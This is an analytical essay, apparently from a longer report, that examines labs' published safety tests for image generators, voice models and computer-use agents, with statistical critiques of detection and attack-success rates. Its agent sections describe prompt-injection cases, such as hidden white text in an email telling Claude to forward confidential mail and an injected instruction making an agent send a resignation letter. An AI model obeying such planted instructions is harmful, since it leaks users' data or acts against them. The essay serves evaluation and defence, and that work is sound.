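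The final 78.1% detection rate is a rough estimate. If the 64 pictures were a random sample of difficult cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 67% and 87%. OpenAI had also used these pictures to compare versions of the classifier, so the final version might do worse on new ones.

OpenAI then used the classifier to improve pictures as well as block them. Early versions of DALL·E 3 occasionally responded to harmless prompts, such as one about a picnic in the park, with suggestive images, especially of women. In the launched version, when the classifier flags a picture, the system reruns the prompt and uses the classifier to steer the new picture away from such content. OpenAI reported that the launched version had a 0.7% rate of such images on prompts chosen to provoke them. However, its tests relied on classifiers to judge the output. If the grader was similar to the steering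 classifier, it would probably have missed the same pictures.

### Rewriting prompts to vary the people shown

In July 2022 OpenAI introduced a technique to vary the people in DALL·E 2's pictures when a prompt, such as "firefighter", gave no race or gender. OpenAI applied it at the system level but didn't explain how it worked in the announcement. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI didn't give the underlying percentages, so the rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. The result also doesn't measure whether users got the picture they wanted.

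OpenAI disclosed more about its method for DALL·E 3. ChatGPT expands a user's vague request into a detailed prompt for the image generator. During the alpha trial, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions to describe a wider range of people. OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT added a race or gender to the prompts that needed one, and measured how varied the additions were.

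The new instructions raised the score on this measure from 60.8 to 64.0. A second round of rewriting by a specially trained model raised it to 77.1, but OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0 because of speed and user experience. OpenAI cautioned that the scores are meaningful only relative to one another.

OpenAI also warned that rewriting could change the meaning of a prompt, introduce biases, or go against what a user wanted. In early versions, ChatGPT sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human characteristics to things that weren't human. The description of one person could also affect how the model depicted another. When a prompt asked for a woman playing the violin beside an Asian man with a guitar, the model tended to make the violinist Asian too. This didn't happen when the prompt described the guitarist as African.

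Rewriting a prompt can also produce historically inaccurate images, as happened with Google's Gemini in 2024. The 2025 addendum reports a test for this that uses prompts such as "The founding fathers", where the user expects particular people. DALL·E 3's images matched the expected characteristics 92% of the time, and GPT-4o's did 97% of the time. A generator that passes this test can still show too little variety when a prompt doesn't specify what people should look like, so evaluators need to test those prompts too.

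OpenAI measured how often its image generators showed men and white people in response to prompts such as "a doctor" and "a happy person". For prompts about one person, 86% of DALL·E 3's pictures showed men and 90% showed white people. GPT-4o's figures were 79% and 67%. The result for men is surprising because the DALL·E 3 system card had said that the model disproportionately showed women. The most likely explanation is that alpha users and evaluators used different prompts, so neither result describes the model's bias in general. Prompt rewriting also seems to have done little to vary the people shown for the evaluators' prompts.

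The evaluators generated 20 pictures for each prompt. GPT-4o showed more than one gender for 46% of the prompts about individuals, up from 35% for DALL·E 3. For the other 54%, all 20 of GPT-4o's pictures showed the same gender. OpenAI also measured Shannon entropy, which is 0 when every picture shows the same group and 1 when the groups are equally common. If GPT-4o had shown 79% men for every prompt, its entropy would have been about 0.74, but OpenAI reported 0.27. If that figure is an average over prompts, it suggests that the model showed nearly all men for some prompts and nearly all women for others.

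### What OpenAI counted as new risk

The 2025 addendum covers the "marginal risks" that GPT-4o's image generator added to those of earlier products. The model could produce photorealistic images, alter photographs and include readable text, and OpenAI thought these abilities could together create further risks. OpenAI didn't repeat its tests for catastrophic risks because it had already run them on GPT-4o.

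One new safeguard was a classifier that checked whether uploaded pictures contained a photorealistic child, since OpenAI didn't allow edits to such pictures at launch. On nearly 4,000 test images, it caught 97% of the pictures that showed a child (a recall of 0.97), and 80% of the pictures it flagged did show one (a precision of 0.80). OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, which seems reasonable because a false alarm only stops an adult from editing a photograph.

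OpenAI also changed its rule for public figures. With DALL·E 3 in 2023, it tried to block all pictures of them, and its tests counted any that got through as failures. In 2025 it allowed pictures of adult public figures unless the pictures broke another policy or the person had opted out. The same harmless picture of a politician could therefore fail the 2023 test and pass the 2025 one.

By November 2026, people were creating 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). OpenAI now publishes a system card for each new version of its image generator, and its *Deployment safety* page lists one for Images 2.6. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5, from April and September 2026, show how much the tests have changed since DALL·E 3.

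OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 describes a test in which evaluators wrote prompts designed to produce prohibited pictures and had an automated grader judge each result ten times. Of the 3,112 pictures, 685 broke the rules. Filters on the prompts would have caught 529 of these, and filters on the images would have caught 598. Together, the filters would have caught 658, leaving 27 that a user would have seen.

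The product also has a thinking mode, which reasons about a request before drawing. In this mode, 6.7% of the pictures broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode, but the filters caught a smaller share of those that did (87.5% against 96.1%). In both modes, about 99% of the pictures were either harmless or blocked, so comparing only the filters would make thinking mode look more dangerous than it was.

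The two versions of Images 2.5 produced unsafe pictures that the filters missed on 1.09% and 1.41% of test prompts. The rate for Images 2.0 was 1.64%, but OpenAI found that the differences weren't statistically significant. In April, Images 2.0 had failed on 27 of 3,112 pictures, or 0.9%, so its failure rate nearly doubled between the two cards. A different set of prompts or a different way of grading could by itself explain the increase. These rates can't be applied to ordinary use, because the evaluators chose prompts that were likely to cause trouble.

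In both cards OpenAI named more convincing deepfakes as the new risk, but neither card gives a separate failure rate for them, so the results don't show how well the system handles that risk. The Images 2.5 card puts fabricated or compromising pictures of real people in an "other" category, along with religious satire and attempts to get around the safeguards. Some deepfakes may also be counted under the sexual and political headings.

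For Images 2.0, OpenAI tested whether readable text in images could help people make weapons. It asked the model for infographics about dangerous substances such as biotoxins and had a bioweapons expert check the results. The expert thought a few were accurate enough that they might help a novice. OpenAI then applied stricter safeguards and tested its monitor on 772 images of this kind.

### Text tests converted into speech

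For Images 2.5, OpenAI adapted its text tests on biology and hacking by having the model write its answers inside a picture. It similarly reused text tests for GPT-4o's voice mode by converting them to speech. Evaluators played the spoken prompts to the model and usually graded a transcript of the reply, which let OpenAI compare speech directly with text.

OpenAI's model gave safe replies 95% of the time in text and 93% in audio. It avoided refusing acceptable requests 81% of the time in text and 82% in audio. OpenAI concluded that the safety training had carried over well to speech. That seems fair for the words themselves, although unsafe replies were more common in audio, at seven in 100 compared with five in text.

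A grader reading a transcript can't tell whether the model spoke an acceptable sentence in a mocking or seductive tone. OpenAI acknowledged that transcripts also leave out sound effects, background noises and changes of voice. Some prompts, such as equations and computer code, don't convert well to speech, and the model may answer wrongly only because the synthesiser mispronounced the question. OpenAI mostly avoided such prompts because people are unlikely to say them aloud.

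The evaluators compared OpenAI's three standard voices with 27 English voice samples from speakers from many countries, using questions about general knowledge and common sense. The model scored slightly but not significantly lower with the more varied voices, and its refusals were consistent across voices. This is useful evidence that the model doesn't treat some accents worse than others. But Voice Engine generated the speech from those samples, so the test is weaker evidence of how the model handles a real person who hesitates, mumbles or changes their mind halfway through a sentence.

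Other tests concerned what the model might infer from a voice. OpenAI wanted it to refuse questions that no recording could answer, such as how intelligent the speaker is, and to answer cautiously about traits a listener could reasonably hear, such as an accent. Accuracy rose from 60% in the early model to 84% in the launched one. The score combines both kinds of question, so the remaining 16% could be mainly unnecessary refusals to discuss accents or mainly guesses about intelligence, which would be much more worrying.

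### What a precision of 0.96 means in use

After GPT-4o imitated users' voices, OpenAI built a classifier that compares the audio of the model's speech with the chosen preset voice while the model is talking, and blocks the output if they don't match. The test material included other preset voices, human recordings, and clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt. Over a conversation in English, recall was 1.0 and precision was 0.96; in other languages, precision was 0.95.

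Precision depends on how common deviations are, so the 96% figure may not hold in everyday use. OpenAI didn't say what share of the test conversations contained a deviation. If half did, 1,000 conversations would include 500 with deviations, and the classifier would catch them all. For 96% of its alarms to be correct, it would also have to raise about 21 false ones, a false-alarm rate of about 4.2% among the 500 normal conversations.

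Now suppose that in everyday use only one conversation in 1,000 contains a deviation, and that the false-alarm rate stays the same.

| | Test (assumed) | Everyday use (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| With a real deviation | 500 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 500 | 100 |
| False alarms | about 21 | about 4,160 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 96% | about 2% |

This estimate depends heavily on the assumed share of test conversations that contained deviations. If only a tenth did, the false-alarm rate would be about 0.5%, and about 18% of alarms in everyday use would be correct. A lab should therefore publish the false-alarm rate, or at least the make-up of the test set, along with precision.

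The classifier can be a useful safeguard even if many of its alarms are false, because a false alarm ends a conversation that the user can restart, while a miss might let the model speak in the user's own voice. OpenAI made a similar judgement, and admitted that it might be disconnecting more conversations than necessary in languages other than English.

OpenAI also didn't report the size of the test behind the recall of 1.0. If a classifier catches all of 100 deviations, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%. With 1,000 deviations, the limit would be about 0.3%. The published figures alone don't support OpenAI's description of the residual risk as "minimal".

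### Noise, interruptions and later tests

In 2024 OpenAI said that background noise and interruptions could weaken GPT-4o's safeguards, but it didn't measure their effect. They matter because people use voice modes in noisy places like kitchens and trains, and interrupt the model without meaning any harm.

Interruptions became even more important in July 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-Live, a family of voice models that can listen and speak at the same time. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports new tests based partly on recordings from users who had agreed to share them. Evaluators focused on situations that the previous models didn't handle well. They also generated difficult prompts from OpenAI's policies and converted the prompts into speech, much as they had in 2024. The table shows safety scores for the old voice mode and for GPT-Live-1, the larger of the new models.

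| Category | Users' recordings: old, new | Synthetic speech: old, new |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74, 0.97 | 0.63, 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89, 0.96 | 0.72, 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.57, 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88, 0.82 | 0.72, 0.91 |

OpenAI now scored emotional reliance, which it had only named in the GPT-4o card. The new model did much better on synthetic prompts but slightly worse on cases from real users, although that decline wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI noted that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, with users who keep pushing the model towards unsafe answers. The score is based on the model's replies, so it doesn't show how many users become dependent on the model.

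The comparison may favour the new model. When evaluators choose cases because an old model did badly on them, a new model can look better without being safer overall, because it fails on different cases. OpenAI wrote that it transcribed the users' recordings, generated replies and then graded them. It is unclear whether the model received the audio or only the transcript, which would omit any background noise.

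GPT-Live's red teamers tested distorted audio, impersonation and childlike voices. OpenAI wrote that later rounds of testing confirmed its fixes were robust, but it gave no failure rates for noise or interruptions. In separate tests, people compared the new models with the old voice mode for pleasantness and conversational flow, and OpenAI reported a strong preference for the new models. These comparisons don't measure whether noise weakens the safeguards.

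OpenAI could have measured the effect of noise with what it already had in 2024. Evaluators could have added traffic or kitchen sounds to the spoken prompts at several volumes, interrupted the replies at fixed points, and compared the safety scores with those for clean recordings.

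## Measured tests of computer-use agents

People may try to manipulate a computer-use agent by leaving misleading text where the agent will read it. Labs have reported attack success rates from zero to almost 80% for their agents. Much of that range comes from differences between the tests, so the rates are hard to compare without knowing how each attack works and what the evaluators counted.

### How prompt injection works

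A language model receives the lab's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one long input. Labs label each part and train the model to treat web pages as information rather than instructions. But the model has to apply that distinction itself, and a cleverly written passage on a page can cause it to follow the passage as if the user had written it.

In November 2025 Anthropic gave the example of a user who asks Claude to read recent emails and draft replies to any meeting requests. One email contains instructions in white text, which the user can't see, telling Claude to forward confidential messages to an outside address. Claude has to open that email to do the task. If the attack works, Claude forwards the messages and then drafts the replies, so the user may not notice anything wrong.

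The attacker doesn't need a password because the user has already logged in. The mail service receives what looks like an ordinary request from the user. Browsers normally stop one website from reading what a person has open on another. An agent can get around this separation by reading a page on one site and typing what it finds into another, which is often what its user wants it to do.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026, warns that prompt injection attacks are especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, because one instruction on a public page can affect every agent that reads it.

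### Harmful requests and mistakes

An agent can also cause harm because its user asks it to, or because it makes a mistake. OpenAI listed these risks separately from prompt injection for Operator, and so did Google's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model*. Each risk needs its own test, because a model that resists prompt injection may still help a user stalk someone, and a model that refuses harmful requests can still buy the wrong product.

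Evaluators measure how often the model refuses harmful requests. Before the October 2024 launch of computer use, Anthropic's red team identified several ways to abuse it, including creating accounts in bulk and getting around age checks, but considered none imminent. By July 2026 the company had a test of 112 harmful tasks, covering surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Without additional safeguards, Opus 5 refused 93.75% of them, and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, refused 81.70%.

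Mistakes are harder to test for because almost any action can be one. While Anthropic was recording demonstrations for the 2024 launch, Claude accidentally stopped a screen recording and lost all the footage. In another session it broke off from a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. Anthropic found that Claude completed 14.9% of tasks on the OSWorld benchmark, compared with about 72% for people. But this doesn't show how many of the failures would have done damage, because giving up and deleting a file by mistake both count as failures.

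OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers a product that combined Operator's browser with a research tool, a terminal for running code and access to services such as Google Drive. As a safeguard against mistakes, OpenAI trained the agent to ask the user before it completed a purchase, sent an email or took other actions with outside effects. In OpenAI's test, the agent asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, about the same as the versions of Operator based on GPT-4o (90.8%) and o3 (92.1%). OpenAI considered 91.0% an underestimate because many of the apparent failures came from faults in the test.

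OpenAI's agent did better when the stakes were higher. It asked for confirmation before 100.0% of financial transactions and permission changes, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. However, OpenAI didn't report how often the agent asked unnecessarily, and users who see too many requests may start approving them without reading them.

OpenAI wanted the agent to refuse high-stakes financial tasks outright, such as transferring money between accounts. It did so 89% of the time, compared with 98% for Operator's o3 version and 92% for the older version. Its 11% failure rate was more than five times that of the o3 version. OpenAI published the figures side by side but didn't explain the decline.

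### What eight passes in eight tests can prove

OpenAI's staff also tested the agent by hand on eight tasks with a high risk of sharing sensitive data by mistake. It passed all eight, but the test could easily have missed a serious problem.

If the agent fails on a proportion *p* of such tasks, the chance that it passes eight independent tests is (1 − *p*)⁸. This chance is about 5% when *p* is 31%, so eight passes rule out only failure rates above about 31% at the 95% confidence level.

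OpenAI reported another perfect score, ten out of ten, for refusing to make decisions about matters such as housing or credit based on highly sensitive personal data. At 95% confidence, ten passes are still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 26%. Evaluators would need 299 passes in a row to rule out a failure rate above 1%.

The agent's true failure rate is probably much lower than 31%, because the staff chose risky tasks and could have examined each attempt closely. A few manual tests are a sensible way to look for an obvious fault before launch, but they can't show that an agent is reliable enough for a product with millions of users.

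### How well ChatGPT agent resisted prompt injection

OpenAI reported how often its models resisted different kinds of attack. The attack success rate is whatever remains.

| Attack | ChatGPT agent | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or data theft, text browser, synthetic pages | 99.5% | not reported | not reported |
| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 95% | 82% | 89% |
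| Theft of data already in the conversation, visual browser | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Theft of data the agent must first fetch, visual browser | 67% | 58% | 75% |

The agent did best on synthetic pages generated by OpenAI and worse on scenarios based on red teaming. It did worst on attacks that required it to find sensitive data. A third of these succeeded, compared with a quarter against the o3 version of Operator. This decline is worrying because the new agent could reach more of the user's data. OpenAI warned that prompt injection could do more harm than in earlier products because the agent could use more tools at once.

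OpenAI didn't publish the number of test cases, so it's hard to tell how much of the decline is real. If each model was tested on 100 cases, the fall from 75% to 67% could easily be due to chance. The fall from 98% to 89% on financial tasks would be much less likely to be.

The results also cover only the model's behaviour. The product had other safeguards, including automated monitors, confirmation requests and a "watch mode" that paused the agent on sensitive sites if the user stopped watching. OpenAI also restricted the terminal's internet access and disabled memory. Some of these would have stopped attacks that got past the model, but OpenAI gave no success rate for the whole system that people used.

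### Anthropic's measurements from 2024 to 2025

The internal tests that Anthropic mentioned in its October 2024 model card addendum may not have covered attacks from web pages. The addendum defined prompt injection as an attack by "a malicious user" and described improvements in recognising adversarial prompts from users, but Anthropic's launch post warned about third-party instructions in screenshots.

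Anthropic took the risk seriously enough to advise developers, in the addendum, to limit the agent's access to sensitive data and the internet and to keep a person involved in sensitive tasks. But it didn't publish any figure for Claude's resistance to attack, although it published a margin of error for Claude's success at office tasks.

In August 2025, Anthropic began a small pilot of Claude for Chrome, a browser extension. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the company tested 123 attacks in 29 scenarios, of which 23.6% succeeded without safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one case, an email claimed that the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without asking the user.

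Both rates were for an autonomous mode in which Claude acted without approval. Willison (2025) noted in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* that Anthropic didn't recommend that mode. By default, users chose which sites Claude could use and confirmed risky actions such as purchases.

The 11.2% figure is also less precise than it looks. It doesn't correspond to a whole number of attacks out of 123, so Anthropic may have run some attacks more than once. If about 14 of 123 independent attempts succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 18%. Several attacks shared each scenario, which probably widens that range.

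In November 2025 Anthropic published a larger test, with about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts per result. An automated attacker combined techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, counting only those that Claude encountered.

| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
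| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The original safeguards had surprisingly little effect. Replacing Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.5 under the same safeguards would have lowered the attack success rate from 10.7% to 7.6%, while keeping Sonnet 4 and improving the safeguards lowered it to 2.0%. Most of the progress therefore came from the software around the model, especially better attack classifiers and better ways of steering Claude once an attack is detected.

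Anthropic cautioned that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk. It nevertheless opened the extension to everyone on its Max subscription plan.

### When attackers can try again

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over ten attempts, that chance would be about 70% at a success rate of 11.2% per attempt, and about 13% at 1.4%.

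But the attempts may not be independent, because some scenarios may be easy to exploit and others nearly impossible. Suppose attacks always succeed in 11.2% of scenarios and never in the rest. The average success rate is still 11.2%, but an attacker who tries ten times in one randomly chosen scenario has only an 11.2% chance of succeeding. The formula overestimates the chance of success over repeated attempts in the same scenario whenever scenarios differ in difficulty.

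The formula can be checked against published results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test of Opus 4.5 by the security firm Gray Swan. The other rows come from the Opus 5 card, which includes results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a newer Gray Swan test.

| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
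| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan test | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, Anthropic's browser test | 3.7% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% |

The formula overestimates every result, most of all for Opus 5, where the successful attempts were concentrated in 11 of 129 scenarios. Some scenarios seem much easier to attack than others for these models. Users whose tasks resemble the scenarios that are harder to attack face less risk, but they have no way of knowing which scenarios those are.

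The formula can also be too optimistic, because a capable attacker learns from failures and may do better on the tenth attempt than on the first. But repeated attempts also give the lab more chances to notice the attack. Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than real life because the attacker can practise on the test scenarios.

Attacks on an agent that controls a whole desktop can succeed within a few attempts. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 included a test with a graphical interface in which a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These last two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, the number of scenarios in the desktop test that Anthropic reported in July. If the February test was the same size, one more scenario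 with a successful attack would have raised either result by about seven percentage points.

The success rate for a single attempt matters even when it looks small, because an attacker can plant one instruction on a popular page and reach many agents without trying repeatedly against the same user. If 10,000 agents read the page and the success rate is 11.2%, the attacker can expect about 1,120 successes, whether or not the attempts are independent.

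### A retired test and its replacement

*Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that by summer 2026 no attack in Anthropic's browser test from the pilot succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without the additional safeguards. The test was no longer useful, so Anthropic replaced it with a harder one that uses attacks from professional red teamers.

A score of zero on the old test is real progress, but new kinds of attack might still work. Anthropic adds successful attacks to a library that it uses to train later models and safeguards, so its models may have become particularly good at recognising older techniques. It had also changed how it ran the test. Claude now reasoned before acting, and a new grader with manual checks produced fewer false positives. These changes could explain some of the fall in the score since 2025.

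For the replacement test, Anthropic used 129 environments that it had kept out of training. It chose environments in which the agent would always see the attack, and it used a program to check whether the attack had worked. The attacker had ten attempts in each environment. The table gives results for models that reasoned before acting.

| Model | Without safeguards: attempts | Without safeguards: scenarios | With auto mode: attempts | With auto mode: scenarios |
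|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Auto mode has two safeguards. Detectors that Anthropic calls probes scan what the agent reads and warn it about likely attacks. A classifier then compares each action the agent is about to take with what the user asked for, and blocks any action that doesn't match.

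The classifier may account for most of the protection. In the results Anthropic published with the Chrome release, attacks that reached the older Opus 4.5 succeeded 17.6% of the time without safeguards and 16.7% of the time with the best probes available in November 2025. Newer probes are probably better, but checking actions has the advantage that it can catch an attack even when the instruction is well disguised. If the user only wanted a calendar entry, forwarding their mail to a stranger still looks odd.

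More capable models aren't necessarily more resistant to attacks. Mythos 5 is better than Opus 5 at exploiting software vulnerabilities, yet without safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded eight times as often as attacks on Opus 5. Labs have to train for robustness and measure it again for each model.

None of the 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. If the attempts were independent, this would rule out a true success rate above about 0.23%. But attempts in the same scenario are related. Based on the 129 scenarios alone, attackers might still be able to succeed in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios. Anthropic also reported a 0.3% attack success rate for Fable 5 with all safeguards, and said that the successful attacks were in low-severity scenarios.

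The tests outside the browser didn't include auto mode. When Opus 5 controlled a desktop, 0.54% of attack attempts succeeded without safeguards, compared with 7.14% for Opus 4.8. Probes reduced the rate for Opus 5 to 0.25%. All the successful attacks on Opus 5 came from one of the 14 scenarios. The attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario, and about 15 worked in that one without probes and seven with them, so a determined attacker could still succeed.

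Anthropic has also stopped using Agent Red Teaming, a public benchmark on which its models had scored near the maximum for several releases. OpenAI had the same problem with its standard test of disallowed requests, and said in the ChatGPT agent card that it would soon stop publishing the results. Replacing an easy test makes sense, but it makes progress harder to track across releases. Anthropic partly avoided this by running Opus 4.5 on the new browser test, so the old and new results have at least one model in common.

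Anthropic has kept testing for prompt injection since then, including in its September 2026 evaluations of Mythos 5.1. That model refused malicious computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. The newest card, for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also has a section on prompt injection in agents. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the card, covers that section.

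### What OpenAI and Google have published since

OpenAI kept looking for attacks on its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, after releasing it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* describes an automated attacker that the company trained by trial and error. The system writes a malicious instruction, simulates how the agent would respond, reads the agent's reasoning and revises the attack. The system found a new class of attacks in late 2025, and OpenAI responded by retraining the agent and strengthening its safeguards.

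In one attack OpenAI demonstrated, a user asks for an out-of-office reply and the agent instead sends the user's boss a resignation letter. Such an attack takes several steps, so a test that only checks for one forbidden click might miss it. Unlike outside attackers, OpenAI can read the agent's reasoning, so its search may find weaknesses before they do.

OpenAI has published less than Anthropic about how often prompt injection attacks succeed. VentureBeat compared the labs' safety documents in 2026 and found that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 gave a single prompt injection score, based on known attacks through connectors, which link the model to services such as email. Anthropic had published results for four settings, including browsers and desktops. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that this later model is much more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but jailbreaks come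 from the user, so the improvement doesn't necessarily extend to instructions from a web page.

VentureBeat found no published prompt injection results for Google's Gemini 3 models. Google's researchers had tested attacks, including attempts to steal data, and defences in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). When Google built computer use into Gemini 3.5 Flash in June 2026, it said it had trained the model against such attacks but published no red-team results to support the claim, according to The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen*.

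Google also leaves some protection to developers. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* describes two optional safeguards for businesses, one of which requires the user to confirm sensitive actions. Google's *Computer use* documentation also lists scanning screenshots for hidden instructions as optional. A test of the model with every safeguard switched on would therefore be weak evidence about an application whose developer hadn't enabled them.

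The best public comparison between labs comes from Gray Swan's newer benchmark, which it built with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. It contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates for two other versions of GPT-5.6 were 30.4% and 43.9%.

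Anthropic published these results in its own system card, so it had an interest in how the models ranked. But the comparison doesn't obviously favour Claude, because Claude was tested without additional safeguards and the other models may have had some. A greater weakness is that the attacks were fixed in advance. Anthropic warns that a model can resist known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

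### Whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Anthropic argues for wider release on the basis of its layered safeguards. To succeed, an attack has to fool the model, avoid detection by the probes and produce an action that the classifier accepts. If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, together they miss 1%. But if the same attacks tend to fool both, the combined miss rate could be as high as 10%. Anthropic therefore designed the probes and the classifier to examine different things. The fall from 31.5% to 0.08% for Opus 4.8 suggests that the combination works well against the attacks tested.

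Willison called the 2025 version's 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and found it hard to see how releasing such agents could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. Willison also doubted that ordinary users could make good decisions about the risks, but praised Anthropic for being open about them.

Willison's standard is reasonable for security software. An ordinary bug may affect one user in a thousand at random, but attackers look for the case that fails and then use it as often as they can. A success rate of 11.2% would let many of their attacks through, particularly if the same page could reach thousands of agents.

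These rates apply only when an agent encounters an attack, and most web pages don't contain one. If, for illustration, one task in 10,000 involved an attack, a success rate of 11.2% would mean one successful attack in about 89,000 tasks. At 0.3%, it would be one in about 3.3 million. The real share of tasks involving an attack could rise quickly if attackers found prompt injection worthwhile. Severity also matters, since a wrong answer is much easier to correct than a stolen document.

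The 2026 results weaken Willison's objection to the failure rate. On a harder test than the one that produced the 11.2% figure, Anthropic's browser agents now fail rarely or not at all with their safeguards on. But The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* overstates the evidence. When Anthropic published the Opus 5 card, it was still setting up a bug bounty in which outsiders would attack the new model live. No number of failed attacks can prove that an agent meets a demand for completely reliable protection. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has also warned that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and advises organisations to limit the damage it can do.

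Anthropic has also used the improvement to give the agent more freedom. In 2025 users had to approve risky actions by default, and the company advised against autonomous mode. Claude in Chrome now approves actions it classifies as safe, unless users switch this off. That partly answers Willison's concern about relying on users' judgement, but it also means nobody may be watching when the classifier makes a mistake. Anthropic's announcement doesn't report how often the classifier blocks actions users want, which will affect how many people keep it switched on.

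The newer evidence reasonably supports letting Claude do everyday browsing without constant approval. The support is much weaker for a desktop agent, or for an account where one mistake could be very expensive. Withholding access altogether is safer in those cases, because an agent that isn't logged in to a bank can't transfer money, however convincing the instruction is.

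## Limited releases as a source of evidence

Evaluators choose the tasks and attacks in an internal test, so the results depend on how well they guess what people will do with the product. When Anthropic began its pilot of Claude for Chrome, it acknowledged that internal testing could not reproduce the requests people make of a browser agent, the sites they visit or the way malicious content appears there. A limited release lets a lab collect this information while a fault can affect only a few people. OpenAI calls its version "iterative deployment." It gives a small group access, studies what happens, improves the safeguards and then gives more people access. It has used the term for DALL·E 2 and, more recently, for the invitation-only start described in the *Sora 2 System Card*.

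OpenAI explained its reasoning in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), a month before it previewed DALL·E 2. It had opened GPT-3 to a limited group in 2020, expecting political disinformation to be a major form of misuse. Earlier propaganda campaigns had involved long articles, so OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output. But people also used the model to write spam for dubious medical products and to act out racist fantasies, neither of which had been prominent in the company's risk assessments. OpenAI then ran a pilot with longer texts and found that the limit had little effect on violations of its rules.

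### How many conversations it takes to find a rare fault

If a fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations, the chance of at least one case in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ. This is the same formula used for repeated attacks on an agent.

| Conversations | Chance of at least one case | Expected number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10% | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | about 63% | 1 |
| 300,000 | about 95% | 3 |
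| 100 million | practically 100% | 1,000 |

If a fault occurs about once in 100,000 conversations, a lab that runs 10,000 test conversations will probably never see it, but users will encounter it about 1,000 times in 100 million conversations. A limited release with a few hundred thousand conversations would probably produce a few cases. The lab could still miss them, because a user who gets one strange reply may start again without reporting it.

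The formula also assumes that every conversation is equally risky. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead give each query its own probability of producing the fault, so the chance of at least one case is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). They estimate these probabilities from the model's possible answers to each query, including answers it rarely gives. Most of the risk often comes from a few queries. The highest probabilities rise in a fairly regular way as the set of queries grows, so the researchers could extrapolate from a small set to a large one. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

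A factor of ten is a wide margin, but even a rough warning is useful before a launch. The method also assumes that the test queries resemble the ones people will send. This is a larger problem for a new product, because a limited release may be the lab's first chance to collect real queries.

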